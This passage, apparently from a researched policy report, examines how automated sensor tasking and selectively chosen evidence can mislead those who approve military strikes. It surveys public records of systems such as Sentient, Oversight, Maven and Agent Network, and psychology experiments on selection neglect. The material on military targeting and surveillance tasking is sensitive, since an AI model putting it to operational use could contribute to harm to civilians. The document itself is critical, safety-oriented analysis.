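| Daytime, d = 30%, but a 70% chance that the passes were ineffective | 34% |
| Night, d = 5%, passes independent | 35% |

Despite this care, the estimate for the beacons was probably far too high. The wreck lay in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators recovered one beacon and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it made no sound. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed, which made the search long and difficult. They had suspected this and had drawn a second map assuming the beacons were silent. The wreck was in one of that map's high-probability areas.

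The ships' tracks were on record and the receivers were good, but the search relied on the wreck giving off a signal. Receivers that detect mobile phone signals have the same weakness when people have switched their phones off or fled without them.

### An explanation that nobody listed

The proof also assumes that the true explanation is one of the possible values of θ. This assumption fails for the language-model agent described earlier if a clinic has moved in, because the agent considers only soldiers or an empty building. Suppose the agent starts with the two explanations equally likely. On any look, people are visible at the door 60% of the time if soldiers are there and 5% of the time if the building is empty. After three looks that all show people, the agent's probability of soldiers is 99.9%.

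Adding a clinic as a third possibility, with a starting probability of 10%, leaves 45% each for soldiers and an empty building. If people are visible at the door of a clinic 60% of the time too, the same three looks give 82% for soldiers and 18% for a clinic. Three hundred more looks of the same kind would leave those figures almost unchanged, because such looks only help to rule out an empty building.

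Three randomly timed looks with the same results would have led to the same error, so selection did not cause it. But selection can make the error harder to discover. The program picks looks that distinguish between the explanations on its list. If a clinic is not on that list, the program does not favor looks that would distinguish a clinic from soldiers, whereas a random schedule would sometimes include one.

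It would help to reserve some probability for "something else", much as Stone and colleagues did for the first six days. This can stop an approver from reaching 99.9%. But nobody can say how likely a given image is under an unspecified explanation, and staff need a named alternative to know what to look for next.

### When looking for confirmation works

Staff who believe a building is a barracks will tend to look for signs of a barracks. This is usually called confirmation bias, and the usual advice is to look for evidence against the belief. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this advice confuses testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "no" with testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. Under common conditions, an error is more likely to turn up in what they call a positive test, which checks a case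 where the hypothesis predicts a "yes".

Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 buildings are in military use. Staff list 100 buildings they believe are military, and 80 of them are. A look at a listed building, or positive test, has a 20% chance of exposing an error. The other 900 buildings include 20 that staff missed, so a look at one of them has a 2.2% chance. A positive test is therefore about nine times as likely to expose an error. In general, when the list is about as long as the number of real cases, this ratio is (1 − t)/t, where t is the share of all buildings that are military. Positive tests are then more likely to expose errors whenever less than half of the buildings are military.

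Which cases to check also depends on which error one most wants to avoid. In Klayman and Ha's example, a personnel director who mainly fears hiring someone incompetent should check the people judged competent. By the same reasoning, someone who mainly fears striking a civilian building should check the buildings on the target list.

Positive tests mislead when the hypothesis is too narrow. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, given that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 6, 8, 10. These all fitted, because the rule was "increasing numbers". They could have discovered their mistake only by trying a set they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7. In the town example, if staff had listed just 20 of the 100 military buildings, all correctly, looking at those 20 would never reveal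 that they had missed the other 80.

A list of protected places can fail in the same way, with worse results. Looks at registered clinics will confirm that they are clinics and may reveal that one has closed, but they will not reveal an unregistered clinic, which somebody might bomb because it is not on the list.

Klayman and Ha identify a separate problem, which is that some evidence does not discriminate between hypotheses. In one set of studies, people testing whether someone was an extrovert asked what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts gave similar answers. Trucks at a gate after dark may be just as uninformative if clinics take deliveries at night. Suppose trucks appear on 60% of nights at a barracks and 50% at a clinic. If the building is equally likely to be either, seeing a truck raises the probability of a barracks from 50% to only 55%. If armed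 men are visible at the door on 60% of looks at a barracks and 5% at a clinic, seeing them once raises the probability to 92%. Looking for either sign is a positive test, so the truck evidence is weak because of the sign chosen.

Wason's puzzle became much easier when experimenters told people that each set of numbers was either "DAX" or "MED", instead of saying that it did or did not fit the rule. People then treated these as two rules and tested each positively. This suggests giving civilian use its own name and its own list of signs, so that staff look for a clinic instead of for the absence of soldiers. The experiment used a number puzzle, though, so it shows only that wording can matter, and the effect may not carry over to a headquarters.

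### Misses that nobody can count

Commanders want to know whether the tasking system works well, as well as what a set of looks shows about one building. A complete collection record is not enough to judge the system.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Judges who set bail learn whether a defendant returns to court only if they release that defendant, so the recorded outcomes depend on the judges' own decisions and do not represent defendants in general. A tasking system has the same problem, since it can count its finds and false alarms but not the launchers in places where nobody looked.

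D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from his own work for a lender. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved a loan that the software would have refused. There were no such records when the officers had refused a loan that the software would have approved, because the loan was never made. The software's performance could therefore be estimated only as a range, which widens with the number of these refused loans.

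Suppose an area has 100 possible launcher sites. Staff can observe only 60 of them, where they find 18 launchers. An analyst later runs a program on the same records, and it also picks 60 sites. Staff observed 40 of these and found 15 launchers there, but they did not observe the other 20. Even if every look is perfectly reliable, the program's total could be anything from 15 to 35, so the analyst cannot tell whether it beats 18. The analyst also cannot tell how well the staff did, because the 40 sites they skipped might hold anywhere from 0 to 40 launchers. The 18 they found could be all of the launchers or less than a third.

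Lakkaraju and colleagues partly address this problem with a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases many defendants, and their outcomes show what would have happened if a program had detained some of them. A week with twice the usual number of drones could serve the same purpose. An analyst could see which of that week's finds the software would have missed with the usual number. The method does not help with sites that went unobserved even with the extra drones.

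Another approach is to fill in the missing results. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes doing this where human experts consistently agree, on the grounds that they are then likely to be right. That may be reasonable for doctors who all decline to test a healthy patient, but it would be risky for collection managers, who may all skip a valley because it is out of the way. Recording the valley as empty would then treat their shared habit as evidence that nothing is there.

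An experiment can support stronger inferences. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose one in which people make every final decision but receive AI recommendations in only a randomly chosen set of cases. Randomisation makes the two groups of cases alike on average. For example, if the cases are sites, both groups should contain about the same number of launchers. If staff with the software then find five more launchers than staff without it, they must also have missed about five fewer, even though nobody knows how many there were. As D'Amour explains, data from both groups still cannot show exactly how well the software would perform alone, but they narrow the range of possible values.

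The method assumes that a decision about one case does not affect the outcome in another. This is plausible for loans but less so for drones, since a crew that hears a drone over the next valley may move its launcher. Randomly assigning whole districts or weeks instead of single sites would reduce the problem but require a longer trial.

Random looks at places the system skipped would measure its misses directly, but they use sensor time, and a few looks prove little. If 4 of 40 skipped sites held launchers, checking 10 of the 40 at random would miss all four launchers about 30% of the time.

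### What the approver has to be told

For a judgement about a single building, the requirements are lighter. An approver does not need to know how the software ranked its looks, since the reasons drop out of the calculation once the evidence behind them is in the file. Secret or unintelligible software is compatible with a sound inference, but a missing result may not be. At a minimum, the approver needs:

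- every look at the building that bears on the question, including those that found nothing, with its time and sensor;
- any other information that led staff to start, stop or redirect the looks, or at least a warning that such information exists;
- for each look, the chance that it would have shown civilians if they were there, given as a range if necessary, and whether the looks could all have failed for the same reason;
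- the explanations that staff considered, how likely they thought each one beforehand, and which looks could tell them apart.

The starting estimate belongs on the list because it changes the answer so much. The 14% figure, for four daytime passes with no civilians seen, came from a starting probability of 40%. Starting from 10% would have given under 3%, and starting from 70% would have given 36%.

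Staff could put most of this in a short statement: "We made four passes, all at night, and saw no civilians. If civilians were there, passes like these would miss them about four times in five." An approver could see from this, without a formula, that the passes prove little, although experiments would have to test whether people reason this way in practice. Leaving out the second sentence could matter a great deal in a real strike where surveillance showed nobody. If there were no passes, staff should say so, because the probability that civilians are present is then still 40%.

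## Trials and public records of machines that direct sensors

Most published tests of tasking software are simulations. Researchers who run a simulation know what is on the ground, so they can count what the software missed as well as what it found. They also have to decide in advance how to score each observation, and their scoring shows which kinds of evidence they wanted the software to collect.

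### Learning to direct a sensor in a computer game

In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021), Walsh, Menthe and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, tested a learning program for the US Air Force in the strategy game StarCraft II. The program flew one aircraft over open ground where two units, one friendly and one hostile, patrolled in overlapping circles. It had to position the aircraft so that the aircraft's sensor could distinguish them.

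The sensor was perfect in half of the tests, but in the other half its accuracy fell with distance, and from five pixels away it was right half the time, no better than chance. The researchers trained the program both with and without an adviser, a second algorithm that recommended where to fly. The adviser started with a table of the sensor's error rates and picked the position with the highest expected information gain.

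The score was the number of consecutive frames in which the program labelled a unit correctly, up to 10 for each unit and 20 in all. With a perfect sensor, the program scored close to 20 after about 50 hours of game time, with or without the adviser. With the noisy sensor and no adviser, it still scored below 10 after 200 hours and had not learned to watch both units. Adding the adviser raised the score above 10.

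A program can therefore learn to direct an unreliable sensor if someone supplies the sensor's error rates. The test did not compare the program with a human operator or with the adviser working alone. The game rewarded the program for correct labels, which was possible only because the game stores the true identity of every unit. In a war, people may learn the truth about a building only after the strike, or never.

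Walsh and colleagues list what they would add before such a program could help the officer who manages sensors on an E-3 surveillance aircraft. For example, the program would keep a record of what it has already labelled and check each object again from time to time. Without these repeat checks, a label could stay in use long after it stopped being true.

The RAND team also compared two ways of choosing among 50 air missions, a problem similar to scheduling surveillance looks. A greedy program picked missions in order of value, while a slower solver searched for the plan with the highest total value. The greedy plan was ready in two seconds and came within 17% of the best possible total. The solver found a better plan after ten minutes and came within 2% of the best possible total after ten hours.

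| Priority of missions in the plan | Greedy program | Slower solver |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 21 |
| Medium | 6 | 7 |
| Low | 6 | 3 |

The better plan included half as many low-priority missions. If staff give checks for civilian use a low priority, better optimisation could make those checks rarer.

### Photographing what looks unusual

Gibbs (2025), in *Stone Soup Multi-Target Tracking Feature Extraction For Autonomous Search And Track*, trained programs to search a region of airspace and track the aircraft in it. The programs could beat simple search-and-track rules. This is a weaker test than the one used by Wang and colleagues, who compared their satellite scheduler with the strongest competing method.

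In *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025) automated the whole cycle of finding something worth photographing, scheduling a satellite, analysing the image and using the result to decide what to photograph next. They demonstrated the system on ships off the US East Coast, using the positions that ships broadcast and images from several commercial satellites, including one from China's Jilin-1 constellation.

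The software predicts where each ship should be. If the error in that prediction exceeds a threshold, it issues a "tip", which is a suggestion to take a picture. Part of the tip's priority comes from how far the ship has strayed:

deviation = 1 − threshold / prediction error

An error of twice the threshold scores 0.5, and an error of ten times the threshold scores 0.9. A ship in the position the software predicted produces no tip of this kind. The rest of the priority depends on urgency. A scheduler then searches for the achievable set of images and times with the highest total value.

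Weissman and colleagues let a picture's value either rise to a peak and then fall, or fall from the moment of the tip. In the second case, with a decay rate of 0.6 per hour, a tip that starts at 0.9 is worth about 0.15 after three hours, so a fresh tip worth 0.5 would displace it. This is sensible for a ship, because the prediction of its position soon becomes useless. For a building, the value should rise with time, because the longer nobody checks who is using it, the more a new picture is likely to reveal.

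The software can also issue a tip when a new image differs enough from the average of earlier images of the same place. This might reveal that a clinic has moved into a former barracks, if the change is visible from above and a satellite is already photographing the building. The system also accepts fixed areas of interest, so staff could schedule regular images of such a building.

### Defended areas and large fleets

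*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) deals with uncrewed aircraft over territory where an enemy may try to expose or deceive them. Each aircraft collects as much reliable information as it can in its own region while limiting its exposure to threats. A human pilot would make a similar trade-off, so in both cases heavily defended areas are likely to yield the least evidence.

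Large satellite fleets also make it difficult to keep track of which satellite is watching which target. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) describes a simulation in which an auction distributes moving targets among teams of satellites. Each target has an owner responsible for observing it, and reports on a known target go to the satellite that owns its track. Clear ownership could make it easier to compile a collection record for each target.

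The survey *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) describes a more ambitious arrangement in which language models aboard satellites negotiate how to divide tasks. They would exchange summaries instead of raw observations because links between satellites have limited capacity. A summary such as "no civilian activity" would be enough to schedule the next observation, but someone approving a strike would also need to know how likely the sensor was to detect civilians if they were present.

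### Planning aids for collection staff

NATO researchers had a more modest aim a decade earlier. In *Automation within the ISR Collection Management domain*, Coman and Veum (2014) treated assigning sensors to requirements as a planning problem for AI. They argued that an automated planner could do this much faster and give staff alternative plans to choose from.

Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, has built a tool for planning sensor tasking. According to its *ISR Manager Application*, staff first narrow down the available sensors and check that they suit each target. The tool then shows the resulting plan on a map, on a timeline and in words. A collection manager who can compare two plans side by side has a fair chance of noticing if one leaves out a building.

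### Which looks earn credit

The scores and objectives described above reward correct labels, continued tracking, total benefit, reliable collection or faster planning, but none gives separate credit for an observation that could show that a target is civilian.

The RAND score comes closest, because it awards equal points for correct "friend" and "foe" labels. But a program could earn 10 points by labelling either the hostile unit or the friendly one perfectly and never observing the other, so the total does not show which evidence is missing.

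StarCraft II could support a better test. The game has a category for neutral units, and the researchers hid this label from the program so that it had to rely on its sensor. They could let a hostile unit become neutral partway through and measure how long the program took to detect the change. They could also report scores for hostile and neutral units separately. Weissman and colleagues' system could give high priority to possible signs of a clinic if someone wrote a rule for detecting them. The omission comes from what designers have chosen to measure, and the methods don't require it.

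The results from RAND, Gibbs and Wang and colleagues compare software with other software or with simple rules, not with experienced collection managers who have the same sensors and deadlines. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* argues that language-model agents are probably better than people at choosing where to send sensors, because they can take in far more data. That may be true, but these results do not test it.

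### Directing sensors and searching their output

Many systems that news reports call targeting AI search data that sensors have already gathered, and have no publicly known role in pointing the sensors. A practical test of whether software directs sensors is whether any sensor would have been pointed somewhere else if the software had been switched off. Better searching can help footage reach the target package only if a drone has already recorded it.

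Agent Network, which the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) announced in June 2026, appears, on the public evidence, to be a search system rather than one that directs sensors. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The release does not mention sensor tasking. The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and promises commanders "the most current and accurate operational picture possible". If the software only searches existing data, that picture can be no more recent than the latest data on file, which may be weeks old.

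Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports that a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme, speaking about agents across the department, said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. If monitoring agents that search is already hard, reconstructing why one of them left a clinic out of a target option may be no easier.

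Maven Smart System, the targeting software mentioned earlier, is one of Agent Network's foundations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions for software of this kind:

- taking in data;
- generating information suited to each user;
- letting users build their own displays;
- automating steps that carry out a decision;
- sharing a common body of knowledge;
- connecting to existing systems.

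The list does not include directing sensors as a separate function. However, software that can write an order and send it to a unit could presumably also send a tasking order to a surveillance unit, if someone connected the two. Whether the software directs sensors therefore depends on how each headquarters sets it up, and that could change without an announcement.

Maven is also spreading, and had 20,000 active users by 2025. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to every command in October.

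Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender in similar terms, as systems that gather, sort and use intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting. Their description does not establish that any of the three directs sensors, although "gather" could include doing so.

China's Air Target Agent System also appears to work mainly on images that satellites have already taken. Kong (2026) reports in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* that the system uses language-model agents to break down tasks, choose algorithms and recover from failures without human help. It can reportedly act on its conclusions, but it is unclear whether those actions include ordering another image. Its developers still describe larger, real-world use as a future step.

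### What US spy satellites do

The strongest public evidence of machines directing sensors comes from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US spy satellites. Its research programme Sentient was doing at least experimental work on this a decade ago. Talking points from September 2016, which the NRO (2019) later released, list "orchestrated collection" to fill gaps in knowledge as one of Sentient's four core functions. A second declassified paper, NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), says that Sentient "drives automated collection" and has a visual interface to help analysts understand the automated decisions.

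In April 2026 the NRO (2026) announced that its new constellation was operating and had made more than 400,000 collections in 2025. It said that AI and machine learning allow the satellites to do "adaptive tasking", and that military commands were being trained to use the constellation's tasking. This is good evidence that software influences where working satellites look. But "adaptive" could mean anything from skipping a cloudy site to choosing a new target, which would give the software much more discretion.

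The NRO's director told a conference in 2025 that a user should be able to ask how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait and leave the system to find out. According to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025), AI would choose which sensors to point where and when, then combine the results into one report. The agency was also testing satellites, called Big Impact, that can make some decisions themselves.

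By May 2026 the NRO was fielding a framework for AI agents that can coordinate actions across its systems. In the speech *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, the NRO's director also said that future "collection agents" will monitor important information gaps and direct satellites to new military priorities (Scolese, 2026).

An agent that watches for gaps could be very useful to an approver. It might detect that nobody has checked a building for civilians since March and order a new check before the strike, but only if it ranks that gap as important. If it follows the same priorities as a human collection manager, the building could go unchecked for just as long.

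People still take part in the process. NGA, the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, says its analysts and collectors work around the clock on "informed collection orchestration" (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT*, 2025).

### Custody of a thousand targets

Oversight, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, seeks software that can manage satellites with more autonomy and keep constant custody of up to 1,000 targets. DARPA announced in *Oversight Program Aims to Make Space Domain More Tactically Relevant* (2023) that it had chosen three teams to develop the software. According to the programme page, *Oversight*, a human operator would supervise "at an aggregate level", because having people run each satellite does not scale.

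Rough arithmetic supports this. If each of the 1,000 targets needed a look every ten minutes, the satellites would make 144,000 looks a day. Checking each look for one minute would take 300 people working eight-hour shifts. The NRO's 400,000 collections in a year come to about 1,100 a day, which three people could check at the same speed, although one collection may contain several images.

The log for a single target would have only 144 entries a day. Software could summarize these in a short table, so a commander could see one target's history even if nobody could follow all 1,000.

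The public evidence for Oversight does not show operational use. ADS Advance's *BAE Systems to advance autonomous space-based surveillance tech for DARPA* (2025) reports that BAE Systems, one of the three teams, demonstrated a custody mission in a simulation. The company received $16 million for the next phase in December 2025.

### Drones and commercial satellites

Smart Sensor is a US project to give existing drones an autonomous "brain". According to a 2022 poster from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab, the drone should be able to carry out surveillance missions and pass targeting data to other platforms without human help, even when communications are poor. A drone that loses contact has to choose where to point its sensors, and headquarters can only learn afterwards what it skipped. The designers consulted drone crews and intelligence staff about which tasks should stay manual.

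Commercial operators are automating the same choices. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reports a demonstration in which a satellite scheduled its own maritime surveillance. Another company, Auria Space, uses AI agents to plan constellations and coordinate handovers between satellites, according to ISS Tracker's *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view*.

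The same article describes a US Army experiment with a high-altitude balloon that sends detections to an operator in under three minutes, with "no satellite tasking" and no queue for surveillance. The speed is valuable, but observations made outside the queue may be missing from the collection record unless someone arranges to log them.

Riverside Research, a US non-profit, is developing a prototype closer to the language-model agent discussed earlier. An analyst asks a question in ordinary language, and agents work out which databases to search. The plan in *Dynamic Intelligence and Orchestration* also includes ordering new commercial satellite images and directing sensors. The developers are trying to make the language model behave more consistently. This matters for evidence because two analysts who ask the same question about a building should not get different observations by chance.

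None of these accounts describes software that selects which radio signals an intercept receiver monitors. The account of Sentient comes closest, since that system combines several kinds of intelligence and uses a finding from one source to direct collection by another.

| System | What it decides | Human role | Kind of source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | What to collect next to fill gaps | Analysts can examine automated decisions | Declassified agency papers | 2016, released 2019 |
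| NRO constellation | "Adaptive tasking", not explained further | Commands learn to task it | Agency statement | April 2026 |
| NRO collection agents (planned) | Which gaps to pursue | Users ask in plain language | Director's speech | May 2026 |
| Oversight (in development) | Which satellites keep custody of targets | Operator supervises overall | Agency page and trade report | 2023–2025 |
| Smart Sensor (in development) | How a drone carries out surveillance | Some tasks may stay manual | Project poster | June 2022 |
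| Ubotica's scheduler | When a satellite observes the sea | Scheduling is autonomous | Trade report | November 2026 |
| Riverside prototype | Which data to search and images to order | Analyst asks the question | Developer's brochure | Undated |
| Agent Network | Which findings to present as options | Commanders decide | Official release | June 2026 |
| Maven | What to show users, and some steps in issuing orders | Commanders decide | Think-tank study | July 2026 |
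| Air Target Agent System | How to analyse satellite images | Recovers from failures without help | Newspaper report | May 2026 |
| Delta, Gospel, Lavender | How to sort and use intelligence | Support for military decisions | Think-tank study | July 2026 |

### What remains secret

Most of this information comes from organisations that build, buy or promote the systems. They have more reason to describe what the software can do than to publish what it missed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who are outside researchers, say their knowledge of current systems is incomplete, partly because of classification. The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government records, says details of how Sentient works are still scarce.

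The declassified Sentient paper describes an important step in which one component breaks a problem down into signs to look for and sensors that might detect them. The NRO removed part of that description before releasing the paper, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signs ever include those of a clinic or a school, or how much weight the software gives them.

When an observation is missing in a particular strike, the cause might be the software's ranking, a human priority, cloud or a shortage of satellites. The public record would look the same in each case, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. The lack of a documented strike that went wrong because of automated tasking is therefore weak evidence that no strike has gone wrong for that reason.

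A commander with the right clearance could learn much more than the public can, but the systems may not be built to show them that information. Sentient's interface for explaining decisions was for analysts. Scolese similarly says that analysts need time to trace sources and investigate anomalies, while troops in combat need combined information that gives them exactly what they need to know. An approver with ten minutes to decide may get this combined information without the sensor observations that found nothing.

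Scolese also considers tasking algorithms straightforward to verify, because testers can check that they meet their requirements and produce the expected output, although proving that a solution is the best possible is harder. But these tests check only what the requirements specify, so software that never looks for signs of civilian use will pass if no requirement covers them.

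## Experiments on whether people notice missing evidence

An approver who receives a combined picture without the sensor looks that found nothing can still ask what it leaves out. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people ask this, using number puzzles, lawsuits, advertisements and cars that won't start. Many participants judged from the evidence in front of them without allowing for how someone had chosen it, an error researchers call selection neglect.

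### Six numbers, some of them hidden

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports the most tightly controlled of these experiments, run at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, each of them 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. It added numbers from the other side only if it had fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

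In one round, participants who guessed "above" could see 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. A control group of 38 people saw two 70s in place of the hidden numbers, and their mean estimate was 109.8. The 74 people who had to account for the hidden numbers on their own gave a mean estimate of 119.4, almost halfway from 110 to the 130 they would have reached by ignoring those numbers. Over all eight rounds, the difference between the groups was 40% to 60% of the error that would come from ignoring the hidden numbers completely.

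In the earlier example, forgetting the two blank drone passes raised the estimated probability that soldiers were present from 61% to 83%. Half that error would put the estimate at 72%.

Participants differed widely. Of the 224 people in three versions of the experiment with hidden numbers, about a third gave roughly correct answers and just under a quarter ignored the hidden numbers completely. Most of the others were inconsistent from round to round but tended to err in the same direction. If officers vary as much, the same file could lead to different decisions depending on who is on duty.

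Practice with feedback did not help. In one version, 75 people first completed six extra rounds, and after every two they learned the true averages and what their estimates would have earned. In the next eight rounds, they neglected the hidden numbers about as much as other participants did. An earlier set of experiments by Enke, which used 15 numbers instead of six, also found that people neglected the numbers they could not see.

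### One side of a lawsuit

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students short accounts of six legal cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments. Some students also read both, while others read only one side's or only a neutral summary. The researchers told students repeatedly in the instructions that the jurors had seen more. Students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes.

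Brenner and colleagues repeated the test with 203 students who watched actors deliver longer arguments on film for two of the cases.

| Measure | Written cases | Filmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes for plaintiff, plaintiff's side only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Predicted votes for plaintiff, both sides | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Predicted votes for plaintiff, defendant's side only | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Average width of 90% range, one side only | 10.4 | 7.9 |
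| Average width of 90% range, both sides | 11.1 | 8.6 |

Students leaned towards whichever side they had heard. Those who heard only one side were more confident, giving narrower ranges, although their predictions were generally less accurate. A one-sided account is consistent, and people seem to take consistency as a sign that they are right. With the written cases, students who had only partial information became more confident from case to case, while those who read both sides became less confident.

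The bias was largest when the two sides were about equally persuasive. If the same is true of targets, a file of selected evidence would mislead an approver most about the buildings that are hardest to decide on.

In a last experiment, with 149 students, answering one question reduced the bias by more than half. Half of the students had to say whether they expected the unseen side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Predictions from students who had seen opposite sides differed by 2.7 votes among those who answered the question and by 7.1 votes among those who were not asked it.

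However, Brenner and colleagues wrote the arguments to contain no facts beyond those in the background summary, so a student who thought about the missing side could largely reconstruct it. An approver who remembers that nobody observed a building at midday has no way to work out what a drone would have filmed there, although asking about the gap might make the approver less certain.

### When the sender stays silent

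The students in these lawsuits knew that the experimenters had split the evidence between them at random. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) instead studies a game in which a sender decides whether to share private information with a receiver and stands to gain from the choice.

In theory, a receiver should treat silence as very bad news. Suppose a product has a quality score from 1 to 5, and sellers can either show the true score or say nothing. A seller with a 5 will show it. Buyers then know that silence means 4 or less, so a seller with a 4 gains by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and 2, so only sellers with a 1 have no reason to show their score.

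In the experiment, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Senders took advantage of this mistake. On average, they correctly predicted how receivers would act, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more trusting.

Staff officers seldom have such a clear reason to mislead their commander. But an office that has spent weeks on a target folder may want the target approved, and it chooses the images for the brief. An approver who sees no image of the building's entrance should at least wonder whether staff had one and left it out.

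The finding that feedback helps seems to conflict with Enke's result. One possible reason is that players in the game can learn a simple lesson from feedback, that silent senders usually have something to hide. In the number task, people who learned the true average still had to work out why their estimate was wrong. Approvers may not get either kind of feedback, because nobody may ever establish who was in a building that a strike destroyed.

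### Selected successes

Mutual fund companies select evidence in a similar way when they advertise. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that advertised funds had a median performance rank between the 79th and 100th percentile. In their experiments, financial professionals and novices both treated advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. When the company was large and well known, a simple cue about the wider set of results reduced the error. People's skill in statistical reasoning also made a difference.

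The professionals work with such figures and presumably know that companies advertise their best funds, but they were still misled when the advertisement contained no reminder of this. An intelligence officer may similarly know that a brief contains only the clearest images and still read it as a fair sample.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' results. Participants could see results only from projects that someone had found promising enough to invest in, and those who treated these results as typical of all projects were too optimistic. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, because such investors avoid bad projects and leave a better-looking record.

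For the same reason, a tasking system that is better at finding targets could produce a more misleading record. If software sends drones only to the 20 most suspicious buildings in a town and they find soldiers in 15, a commander might conclude that three-quarters of the town's buildings hold soldiers. Less selective software that led drones to soldiers in only five of 20 buildings would give a more accurate impression of the town, but it would find fewer soldiers.

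### Branches cut from a fault tree

Evidence can also be incomplete because a list of explanations is too short. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Richards Heuer described the study for CIA analysts in the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*.

The full diagram had six named branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. One group of experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Another group did the same with a diagram that lacked three of the named branches. Their count for "all other problems" should have exceeded the first group's by the number of cars the first group had put in those three branches, but it was higher by only half that number.

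Suppose the first group assigned 40 cars to the three branches that the second group never saw, and 10 to "all other problems". The second group should then have put 50 cars under "all other problems". If it made the error Heuer describes, it put only 30 there and spread the other 20 over the causes still listed, which made those causes look more common than they were. Non-mechanics made a much larger error.

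Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when the diagram divided it into two branches. A brief that lists "barracks", "weapons store" and "command post" separately but puts civilian use under "other" might therefore make military use seem more likely, both because it divides one explanation into several and because it does not name the main alternative.

The fault-tree study differs from the others because nobody withheld any data. The mechanics already knew why cars fail to start. A commander who reads a list without "clinic" on it also knows that clinics exist, but may not think of them while reading.

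### Three explanations for the error

People might neglect missing evidence because it never comes to mind, because they cannot work out how much it matters, or because they trust whoever selected the evidence to have included everything important. A reminder would help in the first case. In the second, people need staff to do the calculation for them. In the third, they need information about how the selector chose, or a check by someone independent.

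Enke designed several versions of the number task to distinguish forgetting from difficulty with the calculation. In one, the computer chose the hidden numbers at random, so participants did not have to correct for biased selection. They only had to assume that each hidden number was 100, the average of the possible values. Yet the 75 participants neglected the hidden numbers about as much as before, and many again just averaged the visible ones.

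Another comparison varied how hard the visible numbers were to average. Some participants saw 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. The hidden numbers were easy to work out in both versions, because every one was 70. People with the awkward numbers spent longer on the task and still neglected the hidden numbers more. Reducing the number of draws from six to two also reduced the error. Participants seem to have been so busy with the numbers on the screen that they did not think about the hidden ones.

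Finally, Enke gave 72 people a hint, both in the instructions and on the screen, to also pay attention to the numbers the computer did not show them. The hint gave no help with the calculation. On a scale where 0 is a correct estimate and 1 is complete neglect, average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

These results favour forgetting as the main explanation. Almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when asked directly for the average of numbers above 100, or of numbers below it, so most could do the arithmetic. The lawsuit study also fits this account. When Brenner and colleagues asked students about the missing side, they rated it as only slightly weaker than the side they had read, so they had overlooked the other side's case more than dismissed it. Koehler and Mercer also concluded that people in general overlook the wider set that evidence comes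 from, rather than fundamentally misunderstanding selection.

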